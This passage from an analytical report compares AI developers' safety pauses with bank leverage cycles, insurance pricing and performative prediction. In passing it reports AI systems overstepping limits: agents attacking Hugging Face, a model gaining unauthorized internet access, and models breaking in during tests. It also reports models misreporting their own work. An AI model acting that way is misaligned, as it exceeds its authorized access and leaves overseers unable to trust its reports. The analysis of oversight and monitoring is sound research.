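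Outside reviewers could confirm only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs.

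During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI described the ideal as an aspiration: a safety case, which is a complete argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation or nuclear power. If developers made this a firm requirement, they could not continue a run merely because the last one had passed without trouble.

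In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October, because it had behaved poorly in internal tests, not because it had harmed a customer. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model did not stay within its authorized scope well enough and reported poorly on the work it had done.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and set stricter default limits on cyber requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes some weaker results in the model's safety documentation. GPT-6.2 more often left obstacles out of its reports on its own work, and in early tests it was worse than GPT-6 Astra, the version released in September, at resisting attempts to bypass its rules. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and said it was investigating the omissions.

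The omissions matter because poor reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still report better than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI evidently did not wait to solve the whole problem. GPT-6.2 is also more dangerous if its safeguards fail. In a test on recent browser flaws, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Its limits are stricter, but because it is also more capable, the safety margin may be wider, narrower or unchanged.

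### The cases side by side

On November 30 Anthropic announced another delay, postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and alignment. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, chief executive Dario Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

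The table lists the cases in which a developer tightened its restrictions. The last column gives each case's status in early December 2026, including whether the developer had returned to its earlier, thinner safety margin.

| Case | Trigger | Measure | Duration | Condition for resuming | Return to the earlier margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's restrictions, 2025 | Reports of harm to users in distress | More cautious answers | A few months | OpenAI considered the serious problems mitigated | Partly |
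| OpenAI's long-running model | Unwanted actions in internal use | Access paused | Not disclosed | New tests, training and monitoring | No, but OpenAI has reduced interruptions |
| OpenAI after Hugging Face | Attack by its agents | Training for release paused, largest run held back | Two weeks; largest run until August 28 | New security and monitoring requirements | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | Development slowed, release delayed | Just under four weeks | Safeguards judged sufficient | No, but access to cyber abilities is due to widen |
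| Anthropic's tests and training | Break-ins by its models | Outside cyber tests halted, riskier training environments paused | Several weeks for the environments | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI in September | Unauthorized internet access | Training of the most capable models paused | 11 days | Repairs, better monitoring, no internet access | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Release shelved | Never released; successor after nearly two months | A successor OpenAI considered safe enough | Unclear |
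| Anthropic's next model | No incident | Training postponed | At least six weeks | Time for security and alignment work | Delay still under way |

### How much the incidents explain

Incidents very probably caused OpenAI's pauses in July and September. The company acted quickly, made restarting conditional on fixing the weaknesses involved, and gave up time while competitors kept working, even though competition was a reason not to pause. OpenAI said that the September pause hurt its competitive position, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI called for common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

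The length of the August restrictions is harder to explain. OpenAI attributed its slower pace both to the attack and to Astra's new abilities, so it might have restarted the large run sooner with a weaker model. Public pressure also mattered later in the year. California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The incidents produced much of that pressure, so it is better seen as one way a bad record leads to caution than as a competing explanation.

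Most incidents did not lead to a pause of their own. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and California alleges 80 incidents. OpenAI has announced three pauses after incidents. Even if each responded to a different one of the 80, fewer than one in 25 would have led to an announced pause. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI found many of these cases only when it reviewed past activity, and one pause can address many failures. Still, it suggests that an incident's severity and visibility affect decisions to pause more than the number of incidents recorded. A Google team that exceeds its error budget has much less room to weigh such factors.

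OpenAI's growing incident count may also reflect its wider monitoring and its review of past activity rather than more dangerous models. A developer that monitors more closely can appear less safe than one that doesn't, which gives a company with few recorded incidents a reason not to monitor more closely.

There is much less evidence that frontier developers loosen safeguards because of quiet periods. Altman cited a better product, Anthropic revised its policy in response to competition, and OpenAI's changes to the monitor for its long-running model may have been ordinary improvements. Companies also choose what to disclose. They have reason to announce a pause because it looks responsible, but few would publicize removing a check that had caught nothing for months.

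Too much has happened since July to tell whether the new caution will fade, as it did at drug companies after a serious error. OpenAI's monitoring is one restriction to watch, because it adds a cost to every run. If OpenAI spends less on monitoring after a quiet year, it may have found a more efficient detector or stopped expecting trouble. METR is due to assess monitoring and alignment on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and repeating that assessment after such a cut could help show which explanation is right.

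## Procyclical risk-taking in finance and how far the comparison holds

AI developers rarely publish the numbers behind a decision to loosen a safeguard, but large banks regularly publish their measured risk and the size of their holdings. Economists can therefore check whether banks increase their holdings when measured risk falls. Banks generally do, and one simple rule accounts for much of the pattern.

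### How a bank grows when measured risk falls

A bank pays for its assets, such as loans and bonds, partly with borrowed money and partly with its owners' money, which is called equity. Equity absorbs losses first, so it is the bank's safety margin. The ratio of assets to equity is the bank's leverage.

Many banks measure risk by Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. Suppose the bank borrows as much as it can while keeping its VaR no larger than its equity. Then

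assets = equity / (VaR per dollar of assets)

With equity of $10 million, the rule gives these limits:

| VaR per dollar of assets | Assets allowed ($ million) | Borrowing ($ million) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 20 |
| 4% | 250 | 240 | 25 |
| 8% | 125 | 115 | 12.5 |

When measured risk falls from 5 to 4 percent, the bank can borrow and invest another $50 million. If measured risk then jumps to 8 percent, the bank has to sell half its assets, even if it hasn't yet lost any money.

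The managers' risk tolerance stays at a 1 percent chance of losing all the equity, and only their estimate of the danger changes. But if the true figure was still 5 percent when the estimate fell to 4 percent, the larger portfolio has about a 3 percent chance of wiping out the equity, assuming that losses follow a bell curve.

Selling assets quickly can also lower their price. Suppose the bank sells $125 million of assets and prices then fall by 2 percent. It loses $2.5 million on what it still holds, which leaves equity of $7.5 million. With VaR at 8 percent per dollar, it may now hold only about $94 million, so it has to sell another $29 million or so. The bank also calculates VaR from data that now include the price fall. If VaR per dollar rises to 9 percent, the limit drops to about $83 million. Other banks that own the same assets lose money too and may have to sell for the same reason,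 so the sales each bank makes to reduce its own risk increase the risk in the market as a whole.

### The evidence from Wall Street

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, tested the rule on eight large US banks, including Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers and JPMorgan Chase. VaR per dollar of assets was stable from 2001 to early 2007, then rose by more than five standard deviations during the financial crisis. In the second half of 2008 the banks cut their leverage by a similarly extreme amount. The ratio of VaR to equity barely changed, as the rule predicts.

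The five investment banks in the sample followed the rule less closely over the whole period than during the crisis. Under the rule, a 10 percent rise in VaR per dollar would reduce leverage by about 9 percent, but over the whole period leverage was only about 4 percent lower. During the crisis alone, leverage moved almost one for one in the opposite direction to measured risk.

Lenders, rather than the banks themselves, may have imposed this rule, as they do in Adrian and Shin's theoretical model. The owners of a heavily indebted bank may prefer a bad gamble, because they keep the gains while lenders bear much of the loss. Lenders therefore limit how much the bank can borrow, and under fairly general conditions this limit keeps the bank's chance of failure constant.

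The timing also suggests that something besides published VaR influenced leverage. Leverage fell sharply in late 2008, but VaR per dollar peaked only in June 2009, because banks calculate it from past data. The share price swings that investors expected, as measured by option prices, had peaked six months earlier.

In *Comment on "Endogenous and Systemic Risk"* (2013), the economist Bruce Mizrach doubts that VaR and leverage can explain the crisis. He found that leverage across US investment and commercial banks had been higher in the 1980s than in the 2000s. Leverage rose after 2004 among the five largest investment banks, but at Bear Stearns, the first of them to collapse, it was falling by 2006. Mizrach gives more weight to assets that were hard to value, lenders who suddenly withdrew funding, and vehicles that kept risky investments off the banks' balance sheets. Bear Stearns's exposure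 to such vehicles grew from about 3 to 11 percent of its assets in just over two years.

One of Bear's mortgage funds went forty consecutive months without a loss. In August 2006, while that record was still unbroken, Bear opened a second fund with leverage of ten instead of six. The first fund reported a loss in March 2007, and both had collapsed by the end of July. By the rule of three, forty months without a loss are compatible with losses in up to about 7 percent of months. Bear had claimed that subprime mortgages, loans to risky borrowers, made up 6 percent of the funds' exposure, but the true figure was closer to 60 percent. Mizrach does not say why Bear opened the second fund, so the clean record may have been its reason or just a good way to attract investors.

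### Risk that traders create themselves

In the bank example, measured risk rose partly because banks reacted to it. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that comes from participants' own responses and not from outside shocks. In their model, banks' VaR depends on how volatile the banks expect prices to be. VaR limits what banks can hold, and their trading affects how volatile prices actually are.

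The market is in equilibrium at a fixed point, where the volatility banks expect leads them to trade in a way that produces the same volatility. If they expected 10 percent and their trading produced 15 percent, they would have to revise their expectations, but they would have no reason to if they expected 20 percent and their trading produced 20 percent.

The solution depends on *V*, the banks' total capital:

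σ(*V*) = σ₀ · *w* · e^(−*w*) · Ei(*w*), where *w* = *c*/*V*

Here σ is the volatility of prices, σ₀ is the volatility that would exist without banks, and Ei is a standard mathematical function called the exponential integral. The constant *c* depends on the strictness of the VaR rule and on how many other investors there are. With the values that Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand use for illustration, σ₀ is 40 percent and *c* is 12.5, and the formula gives:

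| Banks' capital (*V*) | Volatility per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 11% |

Banks with plenty of capital can buy when others sell, which makes prices much steadier. Banks with little capital have to sell after a loss, which makes prices less steady than they would be without banks. The calm in a well-capitalized market is therefore real, but it depends on capital that a bad shock can destroy. Most risk models treat volatility as coming from outside the banks, so they tend to underestimate danger in calm periods and overestimate it in a crisis. The percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for a real market. Mizrach asks whether the effect is large enough to explain the events of 2007 to 2009.

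Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, show that a similar loop can produce booms and crashes even if nothing happens outside the market. (Basel refers to the international rules on bank capital.) The bank in their model estimates volatility mostly from about the last two years of prices and borrows as much as its VaR rule allows. Another investor, who doesn't borrow, buys when prices are low and sells when they are high.

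As a crash recedes into the past, the bank's estimate of volatility falls. The bank borrows more and buys more, prices rise smoothly, and the estimate falls further. Eventually the bank has borrowed so much that a slight increase in measured risk forces a large sale. Under the rule in the earlier example, a rise in VaR per dollar from 8 to 9 percent cuts the allowed assets from $125 million to $111 million, while a rise from 2 to 3 percent cuts them from $500 million to $333 million.

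This cycle takes about 15 years without outside shocks and about 10 with them. It resembles the long calm before 2008 and the crash that ended it, but the resemblance is weak evidence because Aymanns and colleagues chose some of the model's settings to produce a cycle of about ten years. The model's bank also has leverage of about 6, while real banks typically have about 20. Aymanns and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

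Two other results matter more for the comparison with AI. The system became much more stable when the bank adjusted its leverage slowly. The VaR rule also worked well when the bank was too small to affect prices, because the bank's own actions then did not change the risk it was measuring.

### Does calm lead to crises?

Long before banks used VaR, the economist Hyman Minsky argued that stability leads to instability. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) classifies borrowers by whether their income covers their debt payments. Suppose a company owes $5 million in interest and $10 million in repayments this year. If it earns $15 million, it can pay both, which Minsky calls hedge finance. If it earns $8 million, it can pay the interest but has to borrow to make the full repayments, which he calls speculative finance. If it earns $3 million, it has to borrow or sell assets just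 to pay the interest, which he calls Ponzi finance. Minsky argued that economies shift from hedge finance toward the other two over long periods of prosperity, and that this makes them fragile even without an outside shock.

Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov (2014) named a related idea the "volatility paradox". Low volatility can make a financial crisis more likely because investors respond by borrowing more, even if the underlying danger has really fallen. This is close to the risk compensation in Philip Trammell's model of an AI laboratory.

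*Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) is the best long-run test, with data from 60 countries over as many as 211 years, including 259 banking crises. It measures volatility by how much monthly share returns varied in each country and year, and compares this with the country's long-run trend. After allowing for inflation, debt and other factors, unusually low volatility relative to that trend predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not.

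Low volatility raised the chance of a banking crisis most when it had lasted five years. Each percentage point below the trend then raised that chance by about one percentage point. A typical rich country has a crisis about once in 37 years, or a 2.7 percent chance each year. Volatility typically strays about 3 points from its trend, so five years at 3 points below trend would roughly double the chance of a crisis. Low volatility over only the previous one or two years had an effect about a third smaller.

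Low volatility also came before heavy borrowing. In data from the 1960s onward for credit and the 1980s onward for bank leverage, each point that volatility was below its trend was associated with 0.73 points more excess credit and 0.63 points more excess leverage. This is the middle step of the loop, and there is little evidence of it for AI developers.

Low volatility is a useful but far from reliable warning sign of a crisis. Someone using it to tell a year in which a crisis began from a year in which none did would be right about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Across 48 episodes, volatility in the five years before a crisis averaged only about half a point below its trend, so the calm before many crises must have been slight or absent.

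The relationship also disappears in some samples. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer found no effect before the First World War, when stock markets mattered much less to the economy. They also found none in 24 mostly rich countries between 1967 and 2006, a sample with few crises.

### Other explanations for credit booms

More projects deserve funding in good times, so some of the credit growth that follows a calm period is justified. Similarly, an AI company may loosen supervision because its system has improved. Credit growth is excessive only if it exceeds what the better opportunities justify.

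Another explanation is optimism. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong (2016) found that credit booms predicted crashes in bank shares, and that bank shareholders did not demand higher returns for this risk. In John Geanakoplos's model of the leverage cycle, the most optimistic investors borrow the most and drive prices up. When prices fall, these investors lose the most, and pessimists are left with more of the market. Other economists blame herding, a focus on short-term results, or pay that rewards bankers for taking risks. A banker may match a rival's lending whether or not markets have been calm, much as an AI laboratory may match a rival's launch.

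Calm may itself make people optimistic, so these explanations can overlap. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer tried to separate them by using low dividend yields, a sign that shares are expensive, as a measure of optimism. Low volatility and low dividend yields both predicted excess lending, but a one-point fall in volatility was associated with a 0.56-point increase, compared with 0.21 points for the same fall in dividend yields. Low volatility still predicted crises after they controlled for interest rates and earlier credit growth. These results make it fairly likely that calm contributes to risky lending, though historical data like this can't rule out a common cause.

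### What an AI company has in common with a bank

A software company could run its coding agent by the same rule as the bank. Suppose it tolerates 20 incidents a quarter. Then

sessions allowed = incidents tolerated / incidents per session

Suppose an AI company accepts at most 20 expected incidents. At a measured rate of 1 incident per thousand sessions, it can run 20,000 sessions. At 0.5 per thousand, it can run 40,000. If the rate then rises to 2 per thousand, it has to cut back to 10,000. The incident rate takes the place of value at risk (VaR), and the number of sessions takes the place of assets. Google's error budget works in much the same way, but AI companies seldom publish a limit of this kind.

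Managers learn less from an incident rate than a bank learns from VaR. VaR estimates the size of a rare loss, while an incident rate may count a deleted file and a leaked database equally. Banks can also see prices move every day, so they have plenty of data even when nothing goes wrong. Serious AI incidents are rare, and a company may go months without one. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare behavior is more like VaR in this respect, because it measures how close a model comes to failing.

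Leverage is a good comparison for running more sessions, but a poorer one for giving an agent more autonomy. If a bank doubles its holdings of the same assets, its gains and losses double. Similarly, twice as many sessions of the same work should cause about twice as many incidents. But an agent that no longer needs approval for each command may also cause more incidents per session, or worse ones. The equivalent for a bank would be buying more assets and moving into riskier ones while still using the VaR figures for its old portfolio. Tesla's crash statistics are similarly flawed as evidence for letting drivers text, because texting would change the conditions under which the statistics were collected.

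Equity also has no exact counterpart in an AI company. A tolerance of 20 incidents is a limit, so it can't absorb losses. Backups, cash reserves and employees who can take over the agent's work come closer, because they reduce the damage when something fails. A company that has dismissed those employees is less protected against failures, just as a bank is less protected against losses after paying out its equity to its owners.

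Both industries also depend on models that many companies share. Banks with similar risk models may all have to sell at once, a danger that doesn't show up in any single bank's figures. When many companies use the same AI model, a flaw in it can harm them all at once, even if none of them reacts. A bank therefore needs to know what other banks will have to sell, while an AI deployer needs to know who else relies on the same model.

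In both finance and AI, records can also omit important risks. Mizrach's evidence on Bear Stearns shows that a company can look stable in its records while its risks grow outside them. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training or test run in which models used tools.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no equivalent of a fire sale. A bank that is forced to sell assets lowers the value of what other banks hold, but a company that switches off its coding agent does not make other companies' agents more dangerous, and the news may make their users more careful. There could be some spillover if hundreds of companies dropped the same model in one week and all needed the same human contractors to replace it, but this would be much weaker than the effect of a forced sale on prices.

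In this respect, most AI deployers resemble the small bank in Aymanns and colleagues' model, whose actions don't affect the wider market. But that bank could rely on its measurements, because the calm in a well-capitalized market is real while it lasts. A deployer that has loosened supervision often can't, because its log may show few incidents only because fewer people are looking for them.

AI risk also has no market price, because nobody trades a contract whose price reflects how dangerous a particular agent is. In finance, option prices indicated danger in 2008 months before published value-at-risk (VaR) peaked. An AI company's share price reflects its revenue, costs and competition as well as its safety, so investors may welcome an expansion that makes accidents more likely.

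AI companies usually don't face anything like a margin call, a lender's demand for more cash or collateral when an investment falls in value. A borrower who can't meet the demand has to sell, whatever the investment's prospects. After an AI incident, the developer usually decides for itself whether to pause, unless a regulator can step in, as California's did when it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023. Without automatic demands like margin calls, a single bad week is unlikely to set off a spiral of shutdowns, but companies can also keep expanding for longer after the evidence no longer supports it.

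Some harms from AI also can't be undone. A bank that takes too much risk can often sell its assets, though at a loss. A company can switch off its AI agent, but it can't recall leaked medical records or published model weights, and code with a hidden flaw stays in use until somebody finds it. Cutting back after an incident limits only future harm, so how far a company expanded during the quiet period matters more in AI than in banking.

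The financial evidence is therefore most useful for understanding how a risk limit can permit expansion in good times, even if nobody has become more reckless. It is much less informative about how an AI boom would end. It also can't show that AI developers follow such a limit, since most have not published one.

### Insurance as a financial check on AI deployers

Insurance is the financial channel that can influence deployers most directly. An insurer can charge more for an agent that works without approvals, require backups, or refuse to cover certain uses. It also sees claims from many clients, which gives it more evidence than one company's log provides. Because it needs to know how much each client uses an agent, it has a reason to collect the exposure figures that public incident databases lack.

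But premiums that depend on past losses can reinforce the loop. Insurers commonly estimate a client's future losses by combining its own record with the average for similar clients. Suppose similar companies lose an average of $100,000 a year to AI incidents, and the insurer gives the client's own record 30 percent of the weight. After three years without a loss, the insurer expects the client to lose $70,000 a year. If the client then loses $1 million in the fourth year, its own average becomes $250,000 a year. The insurer's estimate more than doubles to $145,000, although the client's AI agent may be as safe as before.

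Lower premiums after years with few claims also make it cheaper to use the agent more widely. If the client has stopped requiring approvals in the meantime, the discount is based on a record from a period of closer supervision. An insurer can avoid this mistake by asking about such changes and repricing the cover when they occur. This is easiest where use is simple to measure, as with driverless cars. An insurer of coding agents would first have to decide whether to count sessions, commands or hours.

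Past losses are an especially poor guide to risk when many clients use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. Its expected losses are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. If they all come from one shared flaw, each year it has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. It would then have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. During those years the business would look very profitable, and competitors who considered only recent claims would probably offer lower prices.

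Insurers can respond to a large loss by refusing cover as well as by raising prices. Before September 11, 2001, insurers in the United States treated terrorism as a rare danger that cost almost nothing to cover, and most commercial property policies included it without a separate charge. After the attacks caused enormous losses, many insurers excluded terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a federal program to share the losses from future attacks.

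Exclusions can also come before a disaster. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026, half a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The reason for them is more likely to be fear of losses that nobody can yet estimate than a run of large claims. Generative AI has been in wide commercial use for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether premiums for insuring it will follow a cycle of quiet years and losses.

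Insurance also adjusts more slowly than a VaR limit, because most policies run for a year. In the model by Aymanns and colleagues, slow adjustment makes the system more stable. However, a developer may replace its AI model several times a year, so a premium based on the old model's record could be out of date before the policy ends.

An insurance exclusion restores a safety margin only if the deployer restricts its AI agent in response. A company that keeps using the agent without coverage is as likely to have an incident as before, and may have less money to compensate the people it harms.

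## When the response changes the risk being measured

Insurers, banks and AI companies base their decisions on records that their earlier decisions helped to produce. Those earlier decisions may have changed how often a system fails, how many of its failures people detect, or which people and tasks it reaches.

After a research model gained unauthorized internet access in September 2026, OpenAI barred the models in training from going online, which should lower the true rate of break-ins. OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which can raise the number of recorded incidents even if the models behave as before. Similarly, *dynamical models of ai governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, predicts that a newer safety audit will find more misbehavior in an unchanged model, and cites some support in Anthropic's published model cards. Waymo's withdrawal from California's freeways changed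 its exposure, so its next months of data there will include no freeway crashes whether or not the software has improved.

A single decision can have all three effects. Suppose a coding agent causes 2 incidents per thousand sessions and programmers notice a quarter of them, so they log 0.5 per thousand. The managers bring back approvals, which halves the true rate to 1 per thousand. But programmers who approve each command notice half of all incidents, so they still log 0.5 and the approvals appear useless. If approvals also make the agent too slow for easy jobs, programmers may do those jobs themselves. If the remaining jobs are twice as risky as the original average, the logged rate rises to 1 per thousand, double what it was before approvals, even though approvals made every kind of job safer.

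### Steering toward a target rate

A small model shows what happens when managers adjust a safety margin to keep the incident rate at a target. It is an illustration, with no claim to describe a real system. Let *a* be the hazard, meaning the incident rate with no safety margin at all, and let *m* be the size of the margin. The incident rate is

*r* = *a* · e^(−*m*)

so each unit of margin cuts the rate by about 63 percent. The managers' target is 0.1 percent, or 1 incident per thousand sessions. They loosen the margin whenever the rate is below the target and tighten it whenever the rate is above. The margin stops changing when *r* equals 0.001, which gives *m* = ln(*a*/0.001).

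| Hazard (*a*) | Margin where it settles (*m*) | Measured rate | Rate if the hazard becomes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 2% |

An agent with a hazard of 0.5 percent ends up with the same measured rate as one with a hazard of 2 percent, because the managers have given up nearly half the margin. If the hazard then returns to 2 percent, perhaps because attackers find a new technique or the developer replaces the model, the rate jumps to four times the target. For the safest agent in the table, the same return to 2 percent raises the rate to twenty times the target.

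The managers may have acted reasonably. If 0.1 percent is an acceptable rate, a larger margin takes time and money to reduce harm further than they had decided was worthwhile. Google's error budgets rest on the same reasoning. The policy becomes dangerous when the hazard can rise faster than the managers can rebuild the margin.

Reporting delays make overcorrection more likely. Suppose the hazard has just fallen to 0.5 percent and the margin is still 3.0. Each month the managers lower the margin by 0.2 if the latest report is below the target and raise it by 0.2 if the report is above. With prompt reports, they would keep the margin between 1.6 and 1.8. If reports arrive three months late, they keep lowering the margin until it reaches 1.0 and the incident rate is 0.18 percent. The delay then makes them raise it for too long as well. The margin swings between 1.0 and 2.4 in a 14-month cycle,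 although neither the agent nor its work has changed.

A late report does more harm when the hazard rises. At 100,000 sessions a month and a margin of 1.6, a jump in the hazard from 0.5 to 2 percent raises incidents from about 100 a month to about 400. A three-month reporting delay adds three months at the higher rate before managers start to tighten. If they tighten by 0.2 a month, they need another seven months to restore the old margin.

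A steady incident rate is therefore no evidence of a steady margin. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C in October and in January, so nobody can infer the weather from the indoor temperature, but they can estimate it from the heating bill. In the model, the hazard is *r* · e^*m*, so a company that logs only *r* can't calculate the hazard. The company would also need to record each approval step it dropped and each permission it granted.

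### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction*, a computer science paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), gives a general theory of such loops. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Retraining the bank's model on the new data doesn't end the problem, because the retrained model will change the data again.

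Let θ stand for a model's settings, *D*(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its predictions, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for its error on a case *z*. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have predicted the data it produced any better:

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data from *D*(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. The optimal model is the one with the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

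θ_optimal = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data from *D*(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues show that neither property implies the other.

Some feedback loops have no stable point. Suppose a company forecasts that next quarter's incident rate will equal this quarter's, and requires approvals whenever the forecast exceeds 1 per thousand. The rate is 0.5 with approvals and 2 without them. After a quarter at 0.5, the managers drop approvals and the rate rises to 2. They then restore approvals, and the rate returns to 0.5. The forecast is wrong every quarter, even though it always matches the latest data.

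In other loops, the log can confirm more than one forecast, including one that is too low. Suppose an agent causes 2 incidents per thousand sessions. If managers forecast fewer than 1, they rely on programmers who notice a quarter of the incidents, and the log shows 0.5. If they forecast more than 1, they hire reviewers who notice 90 percent, and the log shows 1.8. Forecasts of 0.5 and 1.8 would therefore both match the log, much as banks' trading can produce the volatility they expect. Managers who start with the lower forecast keep relying on the programmers, so they never collect the data that would refute it.

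Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data and the error measure meets standard mathematical conditions. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Safety decisions often violate the first condition, because a company that drops an approval step at a threshold changes its agent's working conditions all at once.

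A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be a bad one when it influences the event. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an event whose chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point lower otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average, but the event then happens about half the time and the average squared error is 0.25. A forecast of zero would have made the event happen 1 percent of the time, with an error of 0.01. Someone who saw only the calibrated forecasts and their outcomes might conclude that the forecaster had no influence on the event.

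Error in this example means inaccuracy, not harm. An accurate forecast of frequent accidents would score well, so a company that wants safety has to choose a measure that penalizes the accidents themselves. Kim and Perdomo (2022) note in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that the theory allows this, because a loss function can reward good outcomes as well as accurate predictions.

### Later work on the loop

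The optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the optimal model requires learning how the data respond to every possible model, while anyone can check whether a model is stable using only the data that result from using it. A company looking for the best level of supervision would likewise have to learn what happens at levels it hasn't tried, including dangerous ones.

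Several recent papers weaken the original assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to random mixtures of models, and its result holds however the data respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable points with exponentially fewer deployments than earlier methods that also allow abrupt responses. Needing fewer deployments would matter for AI safety, where each trial deployment can do damage. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), outside conditions change too, so the stable point moves, as it does in the target-rate model when the hazard returns to 2 percent.

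A feedback loop can also overreact. Suppose 11 incidents would occur in a quarter if managers forecast none, and each incident they forecast leads to precautions that prevent 1.5. If one quarter has 4 incidents and the managers always forecast the previous quarter's count, the next counts are 5, 3.5, 5.75 and about 2.4, and the swings keep growing. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that shrinking each new prediction toward zero can stop such swings however strong the feedback is. If the managers instead forecast half the previous quarter's count, their forecast settles at about 3.1, but about 6.3 incidents occur each quarter. An accurate forecast would be 4.4, so unless the managers correct for the shrinkage, they have stable counts but about 1.9 more incidents per quarter than with an accurate forecast.

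*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to keep risk below a limit at every step, not just at the end. The method starts at a setting so cautious that it causes no loss, such as a bank that lends to nobody, and then loosens in stages. At each stage, the sum of three numbers must stay within the limit: the loss that existing data imply at the looser setting, an allowance for sampling error, and an allowance for how people will respond to the change. Suppose a company tolerates 1 incident per thousand sessions, existing data imply 0.5 at the looser setting, and sampling error could add 0.2. The company may loosen only if the response will add no more than 0.3.

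The guarantee holds only if that last allowance is large enough. Li and colleagues concede that the true sensitivity is typically unknown and that users must estimate it from their knowledge of the field. They tested the method on credit default predictions, and lenders have far more data on defaults than AI companies have on serious incidents.

### Warnings that look mistaken afterward

A forecast of danger can be correct and still fail to come true, because people act on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because any influential forecast changes the economy. Three later scholars showed that a forecast can account for its own effect if outcomes change smoothly with what it predicts. For example, if 11 incidents would occur without a warning and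 people prevent one incident for every two predicted, a forecast of about 7.3 comes true because people prevent about 3.7.

People who issue warnings often don't want them to come true. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe how some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose 100 flagged students would each have a 60 percent chance of dropping out without help, and the help halves that chance. About 30 drop out, so the predicted risk appears to have been twice as high as it should have been. If the district retrains its model on these results, the model will rate similar students as lower risk, and the district may withdraw the help that reduced their risk.

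To avoid this error, the district has to compare the warning with the rate that would have occurred without the response, called the counterfactual rate. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) treats systems that monitor patients in intensive care this way. These systems predict the risk under the policy that would apply without the system, and doctors then try to prevent the predicted outcome.

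The year-2000 computer problem is the best-known dispute of this kind. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, finding and repairing the fault, and few serious failures followed. Some people concluded that the danger had been a myth, while many of the programmers who made the repairs took the lack of serious failures as proof that their work had succeeded.

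The quiet New Year doesn't show whether the repairs were needed, because both sides would have expected it. Skeptics have a better argument when they point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which prepared later and less thoroughly but also had little trouble. Yet those countries benefited from software that vendors had already repaired for everyone, and some depended less on computers, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had acted. There were also failures where repairs fell short. In Sheffield, England, a date error in a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a Down's syndrome screening test.

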